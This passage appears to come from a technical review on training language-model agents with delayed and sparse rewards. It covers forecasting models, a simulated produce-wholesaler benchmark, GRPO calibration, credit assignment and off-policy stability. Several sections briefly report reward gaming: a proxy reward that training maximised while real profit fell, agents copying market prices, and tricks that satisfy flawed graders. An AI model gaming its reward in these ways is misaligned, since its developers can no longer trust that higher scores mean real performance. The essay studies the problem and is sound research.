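| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 generated questions | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Both trained models beat much larger ones. But before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better than an agent that always predicts 50%, so it was easy to improve. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Metaculus score only to 0.239, so simple averaging wouldn't have matched the gain from training. Learning how rarely the events happen might explain more of that gain, and the comparisons in *Future-as-Label* don't rule this out.

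The Polymarket price was far more accurate than any of the models, yet the 2025 model could have made money against it. In a simulation, the model bought one share on each question, choosing the side it thought was underpriced. It spent $433 and made a profit of $52. A forecaster can profit without being more accurate than the market, because it only has to pick the side that the price undervalues. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Turtel and colleagues allowed one cent per share for fees and price movements, which is reasonable for single shares but might not be for larger bets.

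Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports a similar gain in a stronger system. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions and measured the results itself. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Always predicting 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had come true in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The model started well above that level, so it probably learned more than the base rate.

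Mantic's training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score has an upper limit. Its model gained 7 points with the company's research summaries and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. Mantic prepared the summaries before training, so the reward could teach the model to weigh evidence but not to look for it. The same is true of the two Turtel studies. FutureWorld's agents, however, choose their own searches, and the reward applies to those choices too.

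### Answers that leak into the past

Training on past events works only if the model can't see the answer, and a date limit on searches isn't enough to hide it. A news site may update an article after its publication date, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore avoided ordinary search engines in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used an archive that stores the news as it stood each month, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the answer became known. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave some models a tool that retrieves dated Wikipedia revisions.

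The questions can also contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles, and over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks still contained hints about the answer. They rewrote or discarded these questions. When they skipped this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain. When this step was the only filter they used, training needed three times as much data and computing to match the full set of filters.

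Even the choice of questions can reveal information about their outcomes. If "Will the minister resign before 2027?" is asked in early 2025, it can resolve by the end of that year only if the minister resigns, because a no can't be confirmed until 2027. A set of resolved questions therefore contains too many early resignations. For their test set, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions originally scheduled to close before they built it.

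FutureWorld avoids all these leaks because nobody knows the answers when the agent makes its forecasts. However, its agents can visit prediction markets, and they may learn to look up the price instead of weighing the evidence. On the 2025 test, an agent that copied the Polymarket price would have beaten every trained model. Copying is sensible if the developer wants accurate forecasts of events that people already bet on, but it is useless for the shop because there is no market on whether a particular customer will stay.

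### Rewarding answers that aren't yes or no

A yes-or-no question has another weakness as training material. An agent with bad reasoning can still pick the right side about half the time, and the update then reinforces the reasoning. Chandak and colleagues used open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, which are much harder to answer correctly by luck. The model gives one answer and its probability *q* of being right, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches the real one. The adapted Brier reward is

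$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the model has a chance *c* of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is *c*². The incentive to improve is therefore very weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 5% adds only about 0.002 to the expected reward, so the model can do almost as well by giving any answer and assigning it a probability near zero. An extra point for every correct answer would add another 0.03 for the same improvement.

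The experiments fit this arithmetic. Rewarding only correct answers damaged the model's calibration, while using only the Brier reward made it less likely to explore possible answers to hard questions. When Chandak and colleagues combined the two rewards, their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger commercial models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

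### Why some trained forecasters become overconfident

Even when a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, a model can learn miscalibrated ones because the training method can distort the reward. For example, the original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group, which can make the policy overconfident when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and four rollouts forecast 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The last two columns give the average advantage over many such events.

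| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |

Without the division, the correct forecast has the highest average advantage. A single event can still push the policy the wrong way, as when the event happens and the 90% forecast gets the highest reward, but these errors cancel out over many events. With the division, the 90% forecast has the highest average advantage. The rewards of these four rollouts are about three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence much more than it shrinks the benefit when the event happens. The distortion grows as forecasts become more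 extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this effect and tested it on laboratory results. They used records of a large experiment in which biologists had disrupted individual genes in living cells and measured how the cells responded. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a given trait. On genes not seen in training, the model's calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Both versions were right in roughly two-thirds of cases, where guessing would be right in half, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

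The forecasting experiments show the same pattern. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards cut this share to 7.9%. But the model then sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote sentence fragments, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable text.

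The gene study is a sound example of training on physical results, but the model only predicted the results of experiments that scientists had already chosen and carried out, so it didn't learn to design experiments. Learning to do that would require a reward that depends on the agent's own choices, as when an agent runs a business.

### A simulated business with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026), a preprint from the company Oro AI, describes a simulator called SMB Bench. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, with only its own notes and the company's records as memory. It reads the suppliers'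 offers, places orders and updates its notes.

Several of the agent's mistakes become visible only later. If a product runs out, the sales records don't include the shoppers who wanted it, so demand looks lower than it was. If regular customers repeatedly receive too little, they reduce their orders over the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. The agent can protect customers with "cover", an instruction to buy missing goods at a local market, but those goods cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price, and buying them uses up cash needed for future stock.

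The simulator contains six businesses, each with three versions of the quarter. Short deliveries don't drive customers away in the normal version, but they do in the other two. In the third version, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable after day 21. All three versions look the same to the agent on the first morning.

Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models and scored 859 quarters. For comparison, they ran a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders from the cheapest supplier with a small safety margin. The rule earned an average of $6,412 a quarter. Only Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra averaged more, between $7,275 and $7,749, and none of them beat the rule in every run. The weakest model lost $8,667. A program that follows an expert buyer's methods earned $10,795 using only information that the agents also had.

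Models often identified the cause of a problem without fixing it in time. The analysis covered 323 quarters, from nine of the models, in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 21.4% of these quarters, the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In only 3.7%, it both wrote this and extended cover to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 wrote this in 26 quarters but did not act in time in any of them.

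The 3.7% figure isn't the share of quarters in which customers were protected, because an agent that covers every customer from the start has nothing left to correct. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had covered every customer by day 14. Of the 69 written diagnoses, 12 (17%) led to prompt and complete action, which is a fairer measure of the gap.

The agents' orders show the same gap. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The researchers also examined 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more. The model did so in only eight. When the researchers replayed these cases with the orders from the notes, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, so the agents' diagnoses were often good enough to be profitable.

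### Two shortcuts that failed

Bansal and colleagues next tried to train an agent to act on what it notices. Their first reward didn't require waiting and covered a single skill, restocking onions. It scored each morning's order by its estimated effect on profit compared with the fixed rule. Training reliably raised this score, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement in ordering onions didn't carry over to other businesses.

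The reward failed because each onion order affects the rest of the business. Products share a truck, and suppliers charge extra for small loads. Leftover stock takes up space and may spoil before the next delivery is sold. Every purchase also draws on the same cash that pays for cover. The proxy favoured large orders of one product, and in early versions the warehouse had to refuse up to 306 cases a quarter for lack of room. This is over-optimisation, even though the proxy was probably quite accurate for each onion order taken alone.

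They also trained Qwen3.6-35B to copy good agents, using 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable quarters on the training businesses. The model became better at predicting those actions, but when it had to continue from 24 saved mornings, it broke down in 17 cases, mostly because it formatted commands badly. It never made more profit than the original agent. The published records left out the agents' private reasoning, so the model may have copied a long series of actions without the reasoning that connected them.

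### Training from saved mornings

The approach that worked used the simulator's ability to return to any earlier day. The researchers took a quarter that a leading model had already played and restored the business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85. Qwen3.8-27B then played the rest of the quarter four times. The history and the later random events were the same each time, so differences in profit came from the agent's decisions. This lets an agent that affects its outcomes make several attempts at the same situation, as a forecaster can.

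The reward was a single bit. A continuation earned 1 if it finished properly and made more profit than the original agent had made from that morning, and 0 otherwise. With R̄ as the average reward of the four, the advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

If one of the four continuations wins, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −1. If two win, they each get +1 and the others get −1. Half of the 16 groups had no effect on the policy because all four continuations won or all four lost.

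This reward ignores the size of a win, so a continuation that wins by $900 counts no more than one that wins by $1. The researchers therefore compared it with a reward in dollars. The dollar reward scored a crash as a loss of $65,000, which could make bad continuations look good. Suppose one of four continuations crashes and the other three each lose $20,000. The dollar method compares each continuation with the average of the other three, which for a survivor is a loss of $35,000. Each survivor therefore appears $15,000 better than the rest, even if all of them did far worse than the original agent.

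In the actual runs, the continuations that finished in such groups had an average advantage of about $15,300, including some that ended more than $3,000 behind the original agent. Many had also written very long outputs and come close to the length limit, so the updates encouraged behaviour that leads to crashes. Over four updates from the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the one-bit reward. The two methods also calculated the advantage differently, so the one-bit reward may not explain the whole difference. A smaller penalty for crashing might also have improved the results with the dollar reward.

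### The sealed test

The researchers took the training material from four of the six businesses and used the fifth to develop their methods. They kept the sixth for a single final test, in which the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B each played 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Measure on the sixth business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
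| Times per quarter that the agent withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with full protection from the start | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Share of stock shortages whose effect on sales the agent recognised | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The last row suggests that training made the agent stick to a decision it had previously kept reversing, but hardly changed what the agent noticed. In its worst quarter, the untrained agent misread one normal onion order after a partial delivery, concluded that protection wasn't worth the cost, and switched it off 31 times in two days.

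The effect on profit is much less certain. The average difference was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. One pair of quarters accounts for about 60% of the total difference. The untrained agent lost $13,913 in a quarter with an unreliable supplier, while the trained agent lost $3,182 in the matching quarter.

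Results on the fifth business were also ambiguous. The researchers' preset rule for choosing the final model selected the untrained version, but they then tested both versions. Most of the improvement came from better instructions, which the researchers wrote after studying the records of the first four businesses. With the original instructions, the model lost an average of $8,599, partly because of a fixed penalty for unfinished quarters. The new instructions raised the average to a profit of $1,216, and training raised it to $2,419.

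The trained agent had learned to keep its promises to customers consistently, but it relied on the expensive local market to do so, because it kept less than a day's stock on average and deliveries took 1.3 days. It spent $11,868 a quarter there, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the agent's spending there was on goods that a wholesale supplier had been offering on credit. The written instructions probably contributed by telling the agent not to hold more stock than it could sell before prices dropped. The agent had not learned to prepare for its commitments, and training may have given it little chance to, because it covered only the last 5 to 30 days of each quarter, after another model had set up the business.

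### From a simulator to a live business

The training method depends on repeating the same weeks, but a real wholesaler goes through each week only once. The next month brings different weather, prices and customers, so each comparison would be much noisier.

Training in a live business would also take a long time. The 64 continuations in the one-bit training run cover about three years of trading if the starting mornings were evenly spread, and the 12 test quarters for each version cover another three. A chain with 40 similar shops could collect the three years of training experience in about a month, but differences between the shops would add noise. The early rounds would also expose real customers to an agent that sometimes fails to finish the job.

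Delayed effects may be harder to detect in a real firm than in the simulator. Bansal and colleagues kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of sales in four or more of the six businesses. They dropped four kinds of effect below that threshold, including a decline in product quality and walk-in shoppers who stay away after finding empty shelves. The simulated customers also follow fixed rules, so the same mistake always has the same consequence. A real restaurant might leave its supplier because of one bad delivery, or stay for years because its owner likes the driver.

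## How do sparse and delayed rewards affect the speed and stability of learning?

In the wholesaler experiment, half of the groups of four attempts left the policy unchanged, because all four had won or all four had lost. Rare successes make this far more common. If a policy succeeds with probability *p*, and the *n* rollouts in a group are independent, the chance that they all get the same score is

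$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group teaches the policy nothing.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 16 that teach nothing | Rollouts per useful group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 103 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 24 |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 10 |
| 50% | under 1% | under 0.01% | 8 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, which makes them useful for training, but they require more rollouts. At a 1% success rate, getting one useful group takes about 100 rollouts whether the groups contain 8 or 16. At a 99% success rate, only 8% of groups of eight are useful also, but the policy has little room left to improve.

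Learning speeds up as successes become more common. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, with one right answer and one wrong one, the success rate *p* grows at a speed proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Going from 1% to 2% takes about eight times as long as going from 10% to 20%. A training run with a sparse reward can therefore show little progress for a long time before it improves quickly, and a developer who stops it early may be abandoning a method that works.

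A grader's errors also matter more when successes are rare. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 rollouts and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, about ten of every eleven rewarded rollouts are failures.

### One score for hundreds of actions

A rollout's score has to serve for every action in it. With *A* as the rollout's advantage and *T* as the number of actions, the rollout contributes this to the update:

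$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action at step *t*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation in which the policy took it. Suppose each action earns a small reward with independent random noise of variance *v*, and the developer sees only the total. Over *T* actions, the total has variance *Tv*, so the update for any one action includes the noise from all the others. The update still points in the right direction on average, but the developer needs about *T* times as many rollouts to get the same precision as seeing each action's reward separately, or about 200 times as many for a rollout of 200 actions.

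A pass-or-fail outcome can't vary this much, but one action usually has only a small effect on it. Suppose looking up the order history raises the chance that a ticket stays closed from 50% to 51%. In a comparison of *N* tickets, half with the lookup and half without, chance typically shifts the difference in success rates by about 1/√*N*. The shop would need 40,000 tickets for the real effect to be twice that size. If the lookup added ten percentage points, 400 tickets would be enough. Even these figures assume someone already suspects the lookup matters.

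Language models learned from a single final score in the GRPO experiments, so the problem is probably smaller than the arithmetic implies. The same kind of action occurs in thousands of rollouts, and a network that recognises the similarity can combine the evidence from those rollouts.

### Why rare successes and large penalties cause instability

When only one rollout in a group of *n* succeeds, the original GRPO formula gives it an advantage of √(*n* − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of 8 and 3.9 for a group of 16. Some methods divide by the success rate instead of the standard deviation, so a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 15. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) includes runs with this formula, and the wholesaler experiment used it with groups of four. Dividing by the success rate gives hard tasks more weight, but it also makes the update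 depend heavily on one rollout, including anything that rollout did by accident.

A very large penalty distorts the comparison in the other direction by making the rest of the group look good, as the penalty for a crash did in the wholesaler experiment. Capping rewards prevents this, but then the policy can receive the same penalty for a serious mistake as for a disastrous one.

### When one final score is enough

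The variance argument applies to simple training methods. A better method might recover more information from the same final scores, and theorists have asked how much more.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that chooses its own actions and sees only a total reward at the end of each rollout. They designed an algorithm that gets within ε of the best possible average reward after a number of rollouts of order

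$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\; d\; H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. *H* is the number of actions in a rollout, and *d* measures how complicated the candidate explanations of the rewards are. *C*<sub>cov</sub>, the coverability, measures how widely the possible policies spread out. It is small if a single mixture of experience would include, reasonably often, every situation and action that any of those policies would often produce.

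The result has two other conditions. The developer's set of candidate functions must include good approximations of the true rewards and of the true long-term value of each action. The set must remain adequate when the algorithm works backwards from later steps to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues did not need the second condition when an action always has the same consequence. Under these conditions, their algorithm needs only about *H* times as many rollouts as a comparable method that receives a reward after every action.

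The algorithm follows its current policy for some number of steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy, and repeats this with the switch at every possible step. It estimates the rewards and the long-term values together. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first fits a reward model and then explores with it can get stuck, never collecting the data that would correct the model, and that in the worst case this continues no matter how many rollouts it runs.

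They also constructed problems with only two steps in which every method that sees just the total reward needs a number of rollouts that grows exponentially with *d*. If there is a reward after each step, known methods can solve the same problems with a number that grows with *d*².

A simpler example shows how a total can hide information. A lock has 20 switches, and the first step pays 5 cents for each switch in the right position. The second step pays whatever brings the total to $1, plus another dollar if all 20 are right. An agent that sees both payments can change one switch at a time and open the lock within 21 attempts. An agent that sees only the total gets $1 for each of the more than one million wrong combinations. Each policy can choose a different combination, which makes coverability very large, so the favourable result offers little help here.

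Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered records that already exist. They fit a reward for every step, so that the steps in each recorded rollout add up to its known total, and then train on the fitted rewards. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of recorded rollouts and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. *C*<sub>sa</sub> is the coverage condition. It is small if the old records contain, often enough, each individual situation and action that the new policy would produce. They don't need to contain the new policy's complete rollouts.

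Suppose the old agent chose at random between two options at each of ten steps, and the new one always takes option A. Only one old rollout in 1,024 matches all ten of the new agent's choices, but half of the old rollouts take option A at any given step, so *C*<sub>sa</sub> is 2 if the earlier choices don't change the later situations. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data contain nearly as much information as step labels, so when step labels do better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the training methods.

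The difference can still be large, since keeping the error bound constant requires data in proportion to *H*³. The coverage condition is also harder to meet for language models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's situation as everything it has read and written so far, as is usual. Different rollouts then never reach the same final situation, so the records have to cover complete rollouts after all. The result is more useful if the developer can describe situations briefly, for example as "refund issued, customer not yet told", so that many different conversations lead to the same situation.

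### What waiting costs

A five-hour training cycle, like Cursor's, allows about 1,750 updates a year, each based on the results of the one before. If the reward takes 90 days to arrive, only four such updates fit in a year.

While it waits, the shop can start a new batch of conversations every five hours and update the policy whenever results arrive for an old batch. After the first 90 days, it would again make about 1,750 updates a year, but each update would use conversations from a policy 432 updates behind the current one.

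Researchers have studied the effect of delay in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds a term to the regret if each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but multiplies the regret if the rewards can change arbitrarily. The added term depends on *G*, the largest number of results the learner is waiting for at once.

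In the changing case, their method runs separate copies of the learner, so that no copy has to choose again before it gets its last result. If one learner's regret after *n* choices is *f*(*n*), the total is at most

$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

If a learner's regret after *n* choices is √*n* without delay, its regret after 10,000 choices is 100. With 99 results pending, the method needs 100 copies of the learner. Each copy makes 100 choices and has a regret of 10, so the total regret is 1,000. In a stable world, the total would be roughly 200, ignoring constants.

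Later bounds add a separate delay term even when rewards change, so "multiplies" is slightly misleading. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of about √(*KT*) + √*D*, where *K* is the number of options, *T* the number of choices and *D* the sum of all the delays. In the example, with two options, this comes to about 1,140, which is no improvement. More importantly, the delay term keeps growing with the number of choices when rewards change, but not when they are stable. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best possible result in both cases without knowing in advance which one applies.

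The shop's world is stable if customers respond to good service in the same way all year. At 1,000 conversations a day, the shop handles 90,000 before the first results arrive, but the loss from this delay occurs roughly once. If competitors, prices or customers' expectations keep changing, each result reflects conditions from three months ago, and the losses continue.

### How old can the rollouts be?

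Bandit theory does not cover the risk that a neural network's training will collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, 2026) measured this risk by training two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and how many updates the training program made before it sent the newest policy to the computers that generate rollouts. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its average reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

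| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Doubling the refresh interval roughly halved the largest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. This pattern is perfectly regular partly because of how Song and colleagues recorded collapse. A run that refreshes every 32 updates can only be recorded as collapsing at update 32, 64, 96 and so on. They ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the larger model at the longest interval gave the same times.

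The unstable runs of the larger model could improve before they collapsed, so early progress didn't show that a setting was stable. At the longest interval, training remained stable for about 1,400 updates with a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ but failed after 320 with 1 × 10⁻⁷.

If the same rule held for a 90-day delay, overlapping the cycles would achieve very little. Data five times as old, measured in updates, would need a learning rate one-fifth as large. A shop that updated every five hours instead of daily would therefore make about five times as many updates, each about one-fifth the size. In effect, the rule limits how far the policy can move during one delay, and a year contains only four 90-day delays. This extrapolates far beyond the intervals that Song and colleagues tested, and they used plain GRPO without any correction for old data.

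Corrections seem to make a large difference. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained models for 4,096 updates with only four rounds of fresh rollouts, one for every 1,024 updates. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Plain GRPO, new rollouts every 4 updates | Plain GRPO, every 1,024 | Corrected method, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
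| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

The correction is based on the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy that generated it. GRPO normally limits the effect of tokens whose ratio falls outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. As rollouts get older, more tokens fall outside this range, so learning stalls. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the policy learned quickly and then collapsed.

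Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to rollouts with negative advantages. Training makes the tokens in these rollouts less likely, until the current policy would almost never write the beginning of some of them. The later tokens in those rollouts still affect the update, even though the policy would almost never reach them. Tian and colleagues therefore ignore a rollout with a negative advantage once any of its tokens has become far less likely than it was under the old policy, for example one ten-thousandth as likely.

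M2PO, an earlier method that ignores a different set of tokens, also stayed within two points of frequently refreshed GRPO on all five models. Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its scores on the test benchmarks. This inflates the results for every method and could hide a collapse late in a run.

Plain GRPO does worse with old data in other experiments too. Song's runs collapsed within a few hundred updates, while Tian's plain run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower score. It isn't clear which of the differences in models and settings matters. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. In experiments for *BAPO* (2025), older data made the policy's output lose variety faster.

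Tian's results with four rounds of rollouts are encouraging for delayed rewards, because a 90-day outcome allows the same number of rounds in a year. But each round contained 32,768 groups of attempts, with every attempt in a group at the same problem, and a grader scored them immediately. A business would need tens of thousands of resolved cases every quarter, and each case would have only one reply, with no others to compare it to. The math problems also stayed the same between rounds, whereas customers and prices would change. Even with fixed problems, collecting new rollouts helped. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 45.7 when trained on a single round of rollouts and 48.0 when trained on four.

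### Giving earlier actions their own credit

A developer can also add rewards along the way. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The developer gives each situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

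where γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose γ is 1, and the support agent's potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 after it finds the duplicate charge and 0.8 after it issues the refund. The potential returns to 0 when the conversation ends. A successful agent earns 0.3, then 0.5, then loses 0.8 at the end and receives 1 for the outcome, for a total of 1. An agent that finds the charge and gives up earns 0.3 and loses it at the end. The extra rewards always add up to the final potential minus the starting one. That difference is the same for every rollout of a task, so the extra rewards can't change which policy has the highest average reward.

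This method doesn't help plain GRPO, which uses only the total reward for each rollout. It helps when training credits each action with the rewards that come after it. In the example, issuing the refund gets credit for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, since the agent had already made some progress before that action. A good potential removes much of the random variation that earlier steps add to the update, but a poor one can greatly slow training, even though the best policy stays the same.

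An action's advantage can also mean how much its expected final result exceeds the policy's average from the same situation. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, in this sense, can serve as ideal step rewards. Rewarding each action by its expected final result, without subtracting that average, can lead to a worse policy. Doing so counts the same good prospects again at every step, so an agent can earn more reward by staying in a promising position than by finishing well.

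The developer can also learn step rewards from outcomes. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict the final reward from the steps so far and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance that a ticket stays closed rises from 60% to 85% when the agent issues a refund, that step earns 0.25 immediately. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses a similar method for mathematical reasoning. It trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success, and marks a step as an error if the estimate drops far enough.

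The predictor also has to learn from outcomes, and when successes are rare it has few successful examples. Its errors also become part of the agent's reward. For example, suppose the agent asks a question that could uncover either a serious problem or a trivial one. The predicted chance of success falls if the problem is serious and rises if it is trivial. If the predictions are accurate, these changes cancel out over many conversations. If the predictor lowers its prediction too much when the problem is serious, the agent learns to avoid asking such questions.

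Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, and trained a verifier on those labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8% over a verifier trained on final answers. In that comparison, the verifier scored finished solutions, so the result doesn't show how well its scores would work as a training reward.

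The steps an agent takes are harder to label than the steps of a mathematical solution. Oh and colleagues point out that people would have to read very long rollouts, and that step-scoring models often fail on new kinds of task. The usual automatic method continues many times from each step and counts the successes, but this isn't possible when the agent takes real actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

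They propose a score that requires no labels. It compares a model's probability for an action after reinforcement learning with its probability before:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)}$$

The constant β sets the scale. If training reached the best policy for a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this ratio would equal the action's advantage exactly, but real training only approximates that policy. Oh and colleagues used the score to choose between finished attempts, predict failures and locate mistakes, and in their tests it beat reward models trained for the purpose. They didn't use it as a training reward. If a model had learned tricks that satisfy a flawed grader, those tricks would presumably get high scores too.

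### Starting closer to the reward

Starting attempts from a saved point partway through a task makes success more common. If a task has ten steps and the policy gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task in only 0.6% of attempts, and 95% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so provide no learning signal. If it starts with three steps left, it succeeds 22% of the time, and only 14% of groups provide no signal. The developer can move the starting point earlier as the policy improves.

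This requires a system that can return to an earlier state. A simulator can, and so can a model that reasons only in text, since its state is the text. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) applies restarts to a model's own past reasoning. A live business can't go back, but a new agent could take over existing cases near their end. An agent that handles the last ten days of a 90-day contract gets its result in ten days, though it learns nothing about the first 80. The wholesaler agent had a similar gap because its training began late in each quarter.

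A curriculum chooses tasks by difficulty instead. Groups are most useful when the policy succeeds about half the time, so the developer begins with easier tasks and replaces them as the policy improves. Estimating success rates takes rollouts too, and the rates change during training. The easier tasks must also build skills that the hard ones require, and a policy trained mostly on simple refunds may never learn to handle a fraud case. A company that trains on real outcomes has less control over difficulty because it can't choose what its customers ask for.

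### End scores and step-level credit in agent experiments

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of assigning credit. Plain GRPO compares whole rollouts. GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues, also compares actions that different rollouts took from the same situation, based on the rewards that followed. This assigns credit to individual steps without needing a grader to judge each one. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The last two columns add training in which the model learns to predict what the environment will return after each action.

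| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO with prediction | GiGPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 70.0% | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 80.6% | 91.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.5% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Questions with web search, 3B | 43.9% | 41.2% | 44.8% | 44.2% |

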